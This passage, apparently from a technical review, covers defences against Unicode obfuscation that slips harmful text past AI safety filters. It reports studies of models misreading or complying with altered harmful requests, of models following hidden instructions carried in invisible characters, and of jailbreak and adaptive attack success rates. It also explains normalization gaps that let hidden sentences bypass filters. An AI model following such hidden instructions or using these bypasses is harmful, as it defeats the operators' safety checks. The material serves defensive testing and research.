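The full table turns "modern" into "rnodern", which a classifier trained on normal spelling has rarely seen. Cleaning for a classifier should produce text that looks like normal writing, even if a few odd characters remain, so the case-folded copy made for a word list is a poor choice. Creanga and Dinu also used a short table of common look-alikes to reach their 2 percent miss rate.

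### A Polish safety classifier

*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) reports the closest test to a real safety filter, using a small Polish classifier for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. A cleaner placed in front of the classifier replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, repairs unusual spacing and repeated letters, and turns digits used as letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and actual numbers alone.

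They then altered 520 Polish prompts in six ways and counted how often the classifier's answers changed. The classifier answers yes or no for each of five categories, so each alteration gives 2,600 answers.

| | Without cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed, average | 8.7% | 3.0% |
| Macro F1, average | 0.405 | 0.473 |

Macro F1 combines missed content and false positives into one score per category, then averages the five scores; the best possible result is 1. The score on the unaltered prompts was 0.496, so cleaning recovered roughly three quarters of the loss. For look-alike letters alone, no answers changed after cleaning.

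Górski and colleagues call their test a "partly closed loop" because they wrote both the alterations and the code that reverses them, and three of the six alterations had already appeared in the classifier's training. The result shows that the cleaner undoes changes its developers thought of, but not how it would do against a person who studies it and tries something else.

Of the 520 prompts, 505 fall under crime and only 4 under vulgarity, so the macro F1 score depends partly on a tiny sample. The share of changed answers is more reliable, though it counts a change even when the new answer is correct. The set also contains almost no harmless prompts, so the test can't measure whether the cleaner causes false positives. Checking this for a Polish service would mean running the cleaner on everyday messages, including some that quote Ukrainian or Greek.

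People often type Polish without its accents. The cleaner doesn't try to restore them, because the letters alone don't always determine which accents belong. Missing accents changed 2.6 percent of the answers, a small enough share that this approach is worth copying.

### Training on altered examples

Adding correctly labeled altered text to the training data is a form of adversarial training. It may teach the classifier to handle changes that no cleaning table lists. In the experiment by Mady and colleagues, it provided most of the robustness on uncleaned input.

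The benefit of training on altered text varies by model. In early runs for *Baszta*, Górski and colleagues added altered copies to the training data of three language models. On the 520 prompts, macro F1 rose from 0.158 to 0.211 for one model and from 0.601 to 0.611 for another, but fell from 0.282 to 0.269 for the third. Only the first change is large enough to suggest a real effect.

Training on more altered text doesn't always improve a detector. Mady and colleagues retrained their best detector on all of RAID's training data, which gave it about six times as much altered text. Detection rose by 0.55 points on the RAID test but fell by 3.42 points on MAGE, a separate collection.

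The altered examples need to include harmless text. If every training message with odd characters is toxic, the classifier can learn to treat odd characters as a sign of toxicity and flag harmless messages written in decorative letters or pasted from a badly made PDF. RAID avoids this by altering both human and machine passages. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) does the same for Korean with a dataset that pairs each toxic text with a neutral one and includes an altered version of both. A team that supports Korean could use the dataset to train or test a classifier, but not with the same texts for both.

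Górski and colleagues found that test texts can easily end up in training data. Theirs contained text from a Polish benchmark called PL-Guard, including 899 of its 900 test texts and 765 of the 900 in its altered version. Their classifier did no worse on the altered texts than on the originals, which they attributed to memorization, so they discarded the PL-Guard results. They noticed the overlap only because they searched the training data for every test text, a check that takes minutes.

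Adversarial training also ties the defence to one model. Anyone who replaces the classifier has to repeat the training and the tests, whereas a text-cleaning step can stay in place. A customer who buys access to a finished classifier can't retrain it.

### Reading a picture of the text

A zero-width space doesn't affect human readers because it is invisible. Software can avoid its effects too by drawing the text as an image and using optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the image back into characters. Boucher and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as a general defence that works with existing models.

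One defense draws every sentence in a single font and reads it back with Tesseract, an open-source OCR program, tuned to that font. In a test on an English-to-French translation model, with 500 altered sentences for each kind of alteration, this stopped every attack that relied on invisible characters, reordering or deletion characters such as the backspace, and most attacks that used look-alike letters. It also lowered the quality of ordinary translations by 6.2 percent on BLEU, a standard score for how closely a translation matches a human one, because Tesseract misread some unaltered sentences.

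OCR software has improved since 2021, so that drawback may well be smaller today. Other difficulties don't depend on the quality of the software. Latin "cop" and Russian сор ("litter") look the same as images, so the program has to guess the script from context, and it can guess wrong in either direction. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) found that standard OCR models had trouble with text that looks odd but that people can still read. Software that corrects recognition errors can also change words that were right. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) cites earlier studies in which this over-correction was the main failure on unfamiliar kinds of text. *When Vision Fails* (2023) showed that someone can design text to mislead the recognition step itself.

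OCR can also create a normalization gap. Tag characters are invisible in the rendered image, so OCR misses any sentence hidden in them, but the model still receives it. A filter that uses OCR therefore needs a separate check for invisible characters, unless the model also receives the OCR output, including any recognition errors, instead of the original text.

### Classifiers without a word vocabulary

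Newer methods skip the recognition step and train models directly on images of text. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) explains that this might help because altering a word changes its token sequence but leaves its image much the same. In *See the Text*, a model given exam questions as images lost less accuracy from spelling noise than one given them as tokens, and its advantage grew as the noise increased.

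Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, compared such a model, PIXEL, with BERT on two English tasks, judging whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. PIXEL lost substantially less accuracy to typing errors. But it started from a lower level and was much harder to train:

| | PIXEL | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean film reviews | 85.9% | 92.3% |
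| Typical number of passes through the training data before the best result | 21 | 3 |
| Successful runs out of ten, at the best training setting | 9 | 10 |

A slightly higher learning rate (the size of each training step) cut PIXEL's successful runs from nine to none, while BERT succeeded at every setting. Tang and colleagues tested typing errors rather than look-alike or invisible characters. PIXEL should in principle do even better on such characters, since they change the image of the text less, but they didn't test this. For a safety filter, losing six points of accuracy on normal messages to gain resistance to rare altered ones would usually be a bad choice.

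Byte-level classifiers are a less drastic option. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* describes ByT5, a model that processes each byte separately, so altering one letter leaves the bytes for the rest of the word unchanged. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* also describes ByT5 as markedly more robust to noise. Byte-level classifiers are slower, however, because they process a seven-letter English word in seven steps instead of one or two.

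### Combining the defences

| Defence | Works with a finished classifier? | Covers changes nobody listed? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning at inference | Yes | No | Can damage other languages |
| Training on altered examples | No | Partly | New training for each classifier |
| OCR before classification | Yes | Often | Misreads normal text, and needs a separate check for hidden text |
| Image-based or byte-level classifier | No | Often | Slower, or harder to train |

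Most teams should start with cleaning at inference, because it has the strongest evidence and needs no access to the classifier's training. A team that trains its own classifier should also train on uncleaned text that includes altered examples of both harmful and harmless messages, so that the classifier still works when the cleaner misses something. OCR makes most sense when the text is already in an image, such as a scan or screenshot.

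The cleaner for a multilingual service must change less text than the ones in these English and Polish tests. As with word lists, it can fold look-alikes only in words that mix scripts and remove only misplaced invisible characters. It can also remove single zero-width spaces between Latin letters from the classifier's copy of the text, since no language written in Latin letters needs one within a word.

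Checking both the original and the cleaned copy makes sense for a word list, but less so for a classifier that was not trained on altered text. Such a classifier can wrongly flag the original, as the flagged human documents showed, or wrongly pass it, so the filter should use the result for the cleaned copy. The team should also choose the threshold using cleaned messages, because the classifier will receive those in use. A separate test is needed to determine whether the model behind the filter could have interpreted the altered message.

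## Measuring whether the model still understands altered text

A message that the filter misses does damage only if the model can still read it. The classifier tests in the last section measured only the filter, but several studies from 2026 tested the model instead. Small models often misread heavily altered text, and a careless evaluator can mistake that misreading for safety.

### Four outcomes instead of two

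In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, published in October 2026, Pavan Maddula converted each of 300 harmful plain-English requests into six altered forms. Five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, each answered all 2,100 original and altered prompts once, producing 10,500 responses.

Many safety tests sort responses into refusals and everything else. Maddula used four outcomes:

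| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | The model understood the request and gave practical help |
| Safe response | The model understood the request and gave no such help, usually by refusing |
| Comprehension failure | The model answered some other request, or wrongly said the text was unreadable |
| Indeterminate | The response was too empty or garbled to classify |

A much larger language model assigned most of the labels, with the original request available for comparison. The results for five of the seven forms were:

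| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.87% | 76.87% | 0.27% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.87% | 76.33% | 6.33% |
| Invisible characters | 17.20% | 82.13% | 0.67% |
| Digits in place of some letters | 2.40% | 60.40% | 36.47% |
| Heavily encoded text | 0.13% | 32.93% | 65.60% |

Heavy encoding cuts the rate of harmful answers from 22.87 percent to almost zero, mostly because the models fail to understand the requests. A test that counted only harmful answers would therefore make encoding look like an excellent safety measure. The models gave 343 harmful answers to the plain requests. When the same models received these requests in encoded form, 299 of those answers became comprehension failures and only 34 became safe responses. One model answered a request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*, and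 another answered a request about making chemicals with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party.

With invisible characters, 240 of the 343 answers stayed harmful, 102 became safe and one became a comprehension failure. The improvement therefore came from refusals, whereas with encoded text it came almost entirely from comprehension failures.

Counting refusals alone can also overstate how often attacks succeed. If a test counts every non-refusal as a successful attack, encoded text appears to work against these models about two thirds of the time, but the models gave practical help in 2 of 1,500 cases.

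Look-alike letters also made it harder to count refusals automatically. Some models switched languages, and one began its refusals in Cyrillic before returning to English. A script that searches for "I can't help with that" could miss the Cyrillic part.

### Why one model supplied most of the harmful answers

Mistral 7B produced 1,053 of the 1,232 harmful answers, or 85 percent. It had helped with 91 percent of the unaltered requests, so altered spellings had few refusals to get around. Its answers to altered requests therefore mostly show whether it could read them.

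Because Mistral dominates the averages, they say little about the other four models. Taking it out changes the picture considerably:

| Form of the request | Harmful compliance, all five models | Harmful compliance without Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.87% | 5.8% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.87% | 6.4% |
| Invisible characters | 17.20% | 0.9% |

The apparent benefit of look-alike letters disappears. The difference between 5.8 and 6.4 percent is seven answers out of 1,200, which could easily be chance because each model answered each prompt only once.

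The fall to 0.9 percent with invisible characters is much larger, but the characters may not have caused it. Maddula also put those requests inside a question, while the plain ones were direct instructions. Harmful answers from the same four models fell to 0.7 percent in a version with emoji, which used a similar question but no invisible characters. The question wording could plausibly explain both results.

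The invisible characters also surrounded the request and left its words intact. We can therefore infer little from the 0.67 percent comprehension failure rate about whether the model would understand a word like "funding" with an invisible character in the middle.

### What the missing harmless requests leave open

Maddula's study has no benign controls, which are harmless requests altered in the same ways as the harmful ones. Its figures therefore can't show whether a model misreads an altered request for instructions on making a weapon because it has trouble with the text or because something about the harmful request changes its behaviour. Testing the model on a similarly altered request for a bread recipe would distinguish the two, since only trouble with the text would make it misread both.

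The controls would also help interpret the refusals. A model may refuse any message that looks strange, as four models did in the earlier study of encodings they couldn't decode. Maddula counts a short refusal as a safe response, a category defined to mean that the model understood the text. Some of the 32.93 percent of safe responses to encoded text may therefore be refusals of text the model couldn't read.

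The labels also contain errors in the other direction. A person who checked 100 randomly chosen responses agreed with 93 of the labels. For heavily altered text, however, the checker confirmed only 19 of 29 responses labeled as comprehension failures, and reclassified six as safe and two as harmful. The 65.60 percent figure is best taken as a rough estimate for these models, all of which ran in compressed versions that may read unusual text less well than the originals.

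Empty responses can also be mistaken for refusals. Maddula tested a sixth model, gpt-oss-20b, and got nothing back for any of the 300 encoded prompts. Counting those blanks as refusals would have made it look like the safest model in the study. When Maddula reran 46 prompts from the affected part of the test without a length limit, every one produced text. The generation settings had caused the blanks, so Maddula reported that model separately.

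### Understanding a request without acting on it

A model that gives an irrelevant answer may still be able to work out what the request meant. Bin Safi (2026) tested this in *Recoverable but Unused* on ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using Arabic and Hindi requests rewritten in Latin letters and English requests with digits replacing some letters. Normalization wouldn't undo any of these changes, so the results concern the models' reading ability rather than the normalization gap itself.

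Bin Safi gave each model a rewritten request and four similar candidate meanings, then measured which answer letter the model assigned the highest probability. The model never wrote a reply, so it could not refuse. Small models sometimes favour a particular letter, so the correct meaning appeared in each of the four positions in turn. Bin Safi also checked whether each model could match a request to an exact copy, and discarded the results where it couldn't.

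In every remaining combination of model and rewriting, the model identified the meaning of the request more often than it answered or refused the request in normal use, by 22 to 80.5 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning for 78.5 percent of the rewritten Arabic requests but refused only 5 percent of them, compared with 94 percent when the requests were in Arabic script.

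Harmful answers seldom replaced the missing refusals. Between 52 and 64 percent of the responses to rewritten requests were off topic, depending on the rewriting. For any combination, no more than 4.5 percent of responses contained specific, usable harmful content. In many of the comprehension failures Maddula reported, the model may likewise have had access to the meaning but not used it in its answer.

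Bin Safi then asked five of the models to convert each request back to its usual spelling and answer the converted version. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations. One model went from refusing 34 percent of the rewritten Hindi requests to refusing 86 percent. The method depends on accurate conversion, and when a model turned a harmful word into a harmless one, it answered the harmless question.

A model that looks confused in a chat window may read the same text correctly once the product adds a translation or clean-up step, so testing has to cover the complete product. Making the text clearer to the model isn't necessarily dangerous, because the model can't refuse a request for being harmful unless it recognizes the harm.

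In the multiple-choice test, the model only has to choose from four meanings, which is easier than working one out unaided. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the model would have understood the request in ordinary use.

### Hidden instructions and the effect of tools

Invisible characters can also carry text of their own. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) used 8,308 outputs to test whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic would follow instructions that a person couldn't see. The hidden instructions were harmless and conflicted with a visible question, so the answer showed which of the two the model had followed.

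Graves varied whether the models received hints about the hidden text and whether they could run code:

| Conditions | Outputs that followed the hidden instruction |
|---|---|
| No hints and no tools | At most 1.1% for any model |
| Tools but no hints | 0 to 11% |
| Hints and tools | 98 to 100% in the most susceptible cases |

Tools make such a difference because a model can run a program that converts unusual characters exactly, instead of having to recognize them itself. Tools alone did little, however, since a model is unlikely to decode hidden text it hasn't detected.

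The highest figures measure what the models could do when someone pointed them to the hidden text. The first two rows are closer to the risk from a stranger's email or web page, because the stranger usually controls only that document. Graves notes that some attackers can also influence other parts of the prompt, such as a tool's description, and could supply the hints there. The third row therefore has some relevance for a company that lets its assistant install third-party tools.

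Because the instructions only changed an answer, the study doesn't measure how often a model would obey a hidden command to do something harmful. It does show that comprehension depends on the whole setup. If a team tests a chatbot and later lets it run code, it has a different system for the purpose of measuring comprehension, even if the model is the same.

### What is known about newer models

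Newer models have replaced those that Graves tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4. System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, are the obvious place to look for current results. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of one such card from Anthropic, has a section on prompt injection in agents, so developers treat the wider problem as a standard subject. However, published results usually combine many kinds of attack, which makes it hard to separate out the results for altered characters.

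OpenAI's results suggest that its models are getting better at resisting attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks by an automated attacker, but 3.77 percent of attacks hidden in material such as emails and web pages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model do what it was trained to refuse. In jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

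Anthropic's results are more mixed. The company found Claude Sonnet 5 more robust to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6. But it acknowledges in the Mythos 5.1 model card that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A team therefore can't assume that an upgrade improves every kind of safety.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Its fixed disguises, including encodings and role-play templates, succeeded in 0.17 percent of about 47,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent on Claude Fable 5. These rates don't show whether the models understood the disguised requests and refused them or failed to understand them, which is the distinction Maddula's four outcomes were meant to draw.

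### Do more capable models make the problem worse?

One view is that better models widen the gap, because they understand more of the altered text that an unchanged filter misses. The opposing view is that better models also recognize more altered requests as harmful and refuse them.

There is fairly strong evidence that capable models read altered text well. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) found in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* that popular chatbots could answer a question even after nearly all its characters had changed, although they failed to recognize some substitutions. The question was a textbook classic that a model might reconstruct from memory, so the result probably overstates how well the chatbots would read an unfamiliar message.

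There is less evidence that understanding altered text better leads a model to produce more harmful content. The clearest hint comes from Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in Bin Safi's study. It gave usable harmful content in 4 percent of its responses to rewritten Arabic requests, the highest rate of the ten models for that rewriting. It also refused 74 percent of those requests, more than any other model, compared with 97 percent of requests in Arabic script. Better understanding had therefore restored most of the refusals, but not all.

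Several results support the more optimistic view:

- Across Bin Safi's ten models, refusal of harmful requests in rewritten Arabic rose almost in step with the ability to engage with harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.96. Ten models is a small sample, but this comparison includes the controls that Maddula's lacks.
- The sixth model in Maddula's study, which is more than twice the size of the others, misunderstood only 4 percent of the requests with digits for letters and refused or safely handled 94 percent. None of its responses to that form were blank.
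- *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared models across languages. In a sample of Chinese and Hindi answers that weren't harmful, only 40 percent of those from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were genuine refusals. With an English request and a page in another language, refusals made up 70 to 91 percent for larger open models and closed ones.

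These results concern rewritten spelling and different languages more than look-alike or invisible characters, so applying them to Unicode requires some extrapolation. They suggest that the small models used in most published tests appear safe partly because they don't understand the altered text, while the safety of larger models comes more from actual refusals.

Recent models also misread some altered text. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as moderators of Chinese text with altered characters. Of the decisions the models got right on the original text, they got 24.3 percent wrong on the altered text. Human readers identified 99 percent of the altered characters when shown them one at a time, without context.

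Overall accuracy fell by only 5 points, because the alterations also turned many wrong decisions into right ones. Altered text seems to have made the decisions less stable as well as less accurate. The models more often missed harmful messages and flagged acceptable ones.

Wang and colleagues had each model write out the text it saw, state the intended message and then give a verdict. Some models misread the characters, some copied them correctly but missed the message, and some recovered the message but still judged it wrongly. The alterations can't explain all the wrong verdicts in the last group, since the models also disagreed with the reference labels on about a third of the unaltered texts in one balanced subset. Warning the models to expect altered characters raised the share of correct decisions that survived alteration by only about 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

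On balance, the evidence suggests that stronger models will probably understand more of the altered text that filters miss and refuse most of the harmful requests in it. But a product that relies on those refusals no longer has the filter as a second defence, and how reliably models refuse varies from release to release.

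## Testing for missed content and for harm to ordinary text

A filter can miss content that the model understands, and it can block people who did nothing wrong. Heavier cleaning usually makes the first failure rarer and the second more common, because it repairs more altered words but also damages more ordinary ones. A team therefore needs to test for both failures, and nearly all of these tests can use harmless text.

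### Comparing three versions of a message

The basic test sends a harmless string through the whole product and records three versions of it as code points: the raw input, the copy the filter evaluated, and the text the model received after its tokenizer's normalizer ran. The team's inventory of programs shows where to record each one.

The tester runs the filter's cleaning on the text that the model received and checks that the result equals the copy that the filter evaluated. The test shouldn't require the model's text itself to match that copy, because the filter may change its copy on purpose, for example by folding case for its word list. If the filter works on NFC text and the tokenizer applies NFKC, the string 10² fails the test, because the filter evaluated 10² but the model received 102, which the filter's cleaning leaves unchanged.

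This test misses tag characters that the filter deletes from its own copy but leaves in the original it forwards to the model. Cleaning the model's text deletes them too, so the test passes even though the model received a hidden sentence. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends measures that cover this case: checking the original and normalized text separately, raising an alert when normalization removes control characters, and logging the code points removed. The paper's tokenizer parity tests run identical strings through the filter's tokenizer and the model's and fail if the two handle Unicode differently.

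An alert on every removed character would be useless, though. Baktash, Dawodi and Ahmadi (2026), in *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan*, collected 737 survey answers in Dari, the Persian of Afghanistan, and found a zero-width non-joiner in 38 percent of them. A filter that strips joiners from its copy would raise an alert on every one of those answers. The alert should cover only characters that have no function where they appear, and it should inform the team before it blocks anybody. Palo Alto Networks' *Suspicious Unicode character detected in email* (2026) describes a similar commercial alert, with a 30-day training period and a severity of "informational".

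### Pairs of strings with a known answer

Comparing versions shows whether the filter and the model process the same text, but not whether the filter returns the correct verdict. To test the verdicts, the team can add a harmless word such as "café" to the block list of a test copy of the filter, then send it pairs of strings. Some pairs should always get the same verdict. Others contain two different words, and blocking one should not block the other.

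| Pair | Expected result | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| "café" in its short and long spellings | Same verdict | The filter or its list isn't normalized |
| A Persian word typed with the Arabic and the Persian letter kaf | Same verdict | The list matches only one keyboard |
| "funding" with and without an invisible character inside | Same verdict | The filter's copy keeps misplaced characters |
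| Spanish "año" ("year") and "ano" ("anus") | List one, the other passes | The filter removes accents |
| "modem" and "modern" | List one, the other passes | The look-alike table merges them |

The second row comes from a real failure. Persian and Arabic keyboards produce different code points for kaf and ya, and no normalization form merges them. A check for mixed scripts doesn't help either, since both versions belong to the Arabic script. In the Dari survey, participants picked their sources of stress from a list, and a program matched their choices against keywords. Baktash and colleagues found that six of the program's columns contained only zeros. School closures appeared in 442 answers, but the program counted none of them and raised no error. A filter's word list can fail the same way without an attacker, so a rule that never matches anything in a language with plenty of traffic is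 worth checking.

The surest way to pass the "same verdict" rows is to use one normalizer. *A Word-Level Digital Reader of the Prasthanatrayi with Sankara's Bhasya* (2026) describes a Sanskrit reading aid that applies one normalizer to both its dictionary and the text on the page, so every word a reader selects matches its entry exactly. A filter team can likewise run its word list, messages and test strings through the same function.

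Trained classifiers need an extra control because trivial edits can change their verdicts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, used a placebo when they tested models that approve or block an AI agent's actions. The placebo added a space at the end of the user's request and collapsed any double spaces. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed under the placebo from the share that changed under the alteration they were studying. Without this step, a team might attribute a changed verdict to a look-alike letter when a single added space would also have changed it.

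ActiveCampaign, the marketing service in the "funding" campaign, reported that its moderation system gave altered and plain messages the same verdicts. The statement that ITPro quotes doesn't include the number of messages, which is important for judging this result.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a team runs 300 independent tests and the filter misses nothing. If the true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 percent. The team can therefore rule out miss rates above roughly 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate upper limit. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a miss. One miss in 300 tests raises the upper limit to about 1.6 percent.

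Altered versions of the same sentence may not be independent tests. If the team wrote ten sentences and altered each in 30 ways, it has 300 strings, but the filter may catch or miss all versions of a sentence together. In the worst case, the team effectively has only ten tests, and a run with no misses is compatible with a miss rate as high as 26 percent. Results clustered strongly in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests of agent guards. Their 1,220 test steps came from only 58 user instructions, and translating one instruction into Turkish raised the share of its steps that a guard blocked from 12 to 92 percent. They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole agent runs instead of single steps. A filter team can similarly resample source sentences, keeping all versions of each sentence together.

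Splitting the tests by language also makes the estimates less precise. Three hundred tests spread over ten languages leave 30 per language, and even with no misses in the 30 Hindi tests, the true miss rate for Hindi could be almost 10 percent.

Even a low false positive rate produces many errors when a filter checks a large volume of messages. At a rate of 0.1 percent, it flags 10,000 of ten million harmless messages. If there were also 100 altered harmful messages and the filter caught every one, only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. An average rate can also hide errors concentrated in one language. If 1 percent of the ten million harmless messages are in Persian and all 10,000 errors are among them, the filter wrongly flags a tenth of the Persian messages, even though its overall false positive rate is 0.1 percent.

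Measuring a rate this low takes a large sample of ordinary text. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless messages would flag about ten in a sample of 10,000, and a count of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent.

### Why a fixed test set is too kind

A fixed test set contains alterations chosen in advance, but an attacker can see each refusal and try again. At a miss rate of 1 percent, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through. One who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts.

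Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on models that grade other models' answers. A simple fixed attack changed GPT-4's verdict in 32.4 percent of cases, while a search that adapted its wording over 1,000 model calls succeeded in 45.7 percent. For Claude 3 Opus the figures were 29.8 and 42.9 percent. Adapting didn't always help, since the fixed attack worked slightly more often against Llama 3.2 3B. These models are old and the attacks weren't about Unicode, so the sizes of the gaps won't carry over to a text filter. Adaptive attacks will probably still do better against most filters, because a search can always try the fixed attack too.

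*Baszta* describes its own test as partly closed because the same people wrote the alterations and the repairs. A team can avoid this by having somebody outside the project write new test strings and keeping some of them from the people who maintain the cleaner. It should also report how many attempts each tester had, since "no bypass found" means little without that number. On the live service, a long series of nearly identical refused messages from one account is a useful sign that someone is looking for a bypass, and the team can detect it without knowing the alteration. The fixed test set is still useful for checking whether something that worked last month has broken.

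### Languages that need joining characters

The easiest way to harm ordinary text is to delete the zero-width joiner and non-joiner everywhere. The Unicode Consortium gives three examples in its security standard, UTS 39:

| Word | With the joining character | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Persian نامه‌ای | "a letter" | "names of" |
| Malayalam ദൃക്‌സാക്ഷി | "eyewitness" | An incorrect spelling |
| Sinhala ශ්‍රී ලංකා | "Sri Lanka" | "Sri" takes a form that readers find unacceptable |

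The Sinhala name also contains an ordinary space. Removing the space leaves the name legible, but removing the invisible joiner damages it, so a cleaner that treats invisible characters as less important than visible ones is wrong here.

*Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* (2025) lists plural endings, object markers, verb forms and compound nouns among the ordinary uses of the non-joiner. It adds that people writing informally often leave the character out or type a space instead. The same Persian word can therefore appear in three forms, and a word list has to match all of them.

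UTS 39 leaves both characters out of its default profile for identifiers, but it lets a system add them back in three contexts:

- A1 allows a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in the Persian word.
- A2 allows a non-joiner between two letters when the first carries a virama, the sign that cancels a consonant's built-in vowel. The Malayalam word fits this rule.
- B allows a joiner after a letter with a virama, unless a dependent vowel sign comes next. The Sinhala name fits this one.

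A text filter can use these rules to decide which joiners to keep. In "funding", a non-joiner between n and d satisfies none of them, because Latin letters don't connect in this sense and have no virama. The filter can delete it there and leave the Persian word alone. This catches a single joiner inside a Latin word, which the proposed definition of misplaced characters misses. Zero-width spaces need their own rule, since UTS 39's contexts don't cover them.

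The rules are too loose for some languages and too strict for others. Tamil uses a joining character in only one case, so most of the Tamil sequences that the rules allow look the same with or without it. The Consortium suggests permitting only that one sequence. A Persian writer may type a non-joiner after a letter that never connects to the next one, where it has no visible effect, but A1 doesn't allow it. Joiners inside emoji also fail all three rules. A filter should therefore exempt valid emoji and delete any other joiner that fails, instead of rejecting the message. The standard calls these characters "quite rare in practice", which may be true of identifiers, but they are common in Dari prose.

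### Accents, wide letters, direction marks and emoji

Removing accents causes embarrassing false positives, as the Spanish pair in the test table shows. A filter that strips accents and lists the vulgar word will also flag "happy new year" messages. Stripping can hurt a classifier too. *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024) reports that a multilingual version of BERT turned three words in a sample of Arabic into unknown tokens after the marks were removed.

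The same study supports normalizing consistently. In a test on Hindi grammar, applying one normalization form to both the training and the test data raised a program's score from 87.09 to 87.38. The gain is small, but the method has no drawback and keeps the accents. The English-only cleaner of Mady and colleagues is unsuitable for a multilingual product because it would also delete the marks that control text direction in Hebrew and Arabic.

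NFKC's conversion of full-width characters is often helpful in East Asian text. *SentencePiece* (2018) gives full-width Latin letters in Japanese as an example of text worth converting. But NFKC also converts the full-width commas, question marks and colons used in Chinese, so it changes most Chinese paragraphs. An alert for any difference between the original and the NFKC copy has to ignore these conversions, or nearly every longer Chinese message will trigger it.

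NFKC can also damage the test set. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that its Gopher model's tokenizer applied NFKC, which changed the evaluation data as well. The researchers said they would use lossless forms in future. A filter team can protect its test strings by storing them as code points.

*Institutional Books* (2026) describes a project that digitizes library books and normalizes their text in two ways. The published text gets a "soft" normalization, which applies NFC and keeps accents, ligatures and curly quotation marks. A "hard" version adds NFKC and plain punctuation, and the project uses it only internally, to decide whether two passages are the same. The soft version also deletes zero-width spaces, because text recognition software inserts them unpredictably. A chat service has less reason to delete them from the text it keeps, since Thai and Khmer writers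 may need them.

For Hebrew and Arabic, the email rules in UTS 39 are a workable guide to which direction controls to allow. The display name in front of an address may contain the three direction marks, but not embeddings, overrides or isolates, because those can reorder characters outside the name. The part of the address before the @ sign may contain none of these controls. A chat service can allow the three marks and also isolates that are properly closed. The test set should include a Hebrew quotation with a right-to-left mark after its exclamation mark. The filter should return the same verdict with and without the right-to-left mark, and the text that people read should keep it.

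The set also needs a family emoji, a red heart with its variation selector, and the flag of Wales, because flags set off Microsoft's first detection rule.

### What is known about false positives by language

No one seems to have published measurements of how often Unicode cleaning causes false positives in each language. The nearest figure is for English, where Shill and Nandi found that Unicode's full look-alike table rewrote 15 percent of clean documents, compared with 3 percent for their table of 47 pairs. A rewritten document isn't necessarily flagged, but a team could measure the share of clean documents rewritten in each of its languages in an afternoon.

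Several developers have published error rates for safety classifiers as a whole. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports averages of 4.3 and 3.5 percent for its two models over seven benchmarks. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) reports 2.0 percent in Arabic, its hardest setting. The classifier in *Exstill* (2026) flagged 9.8 percent of harmless prompts that sound harmful, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8 and 29.2 percent. All three reports come from the classifiers' developers, and the *Exstill* prompts were chosen to be difficult, so none of these figures can be used to predict the rate on everyday messages.

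Demirkiran and Ernstberger offer the best comparison between languages. They translated only the user's request and left the agent's proposed action unchanged. The table shows how the share of harmless actions that each guard blocked changed from English, in percentage points:

| Guard | German | French | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | +4.7 | +0.1 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +5.0 |
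| Gemma 4 12B | +0.3 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.8 | +2.8 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | −7.6 | −5.4 | −3.8 | −5.3 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

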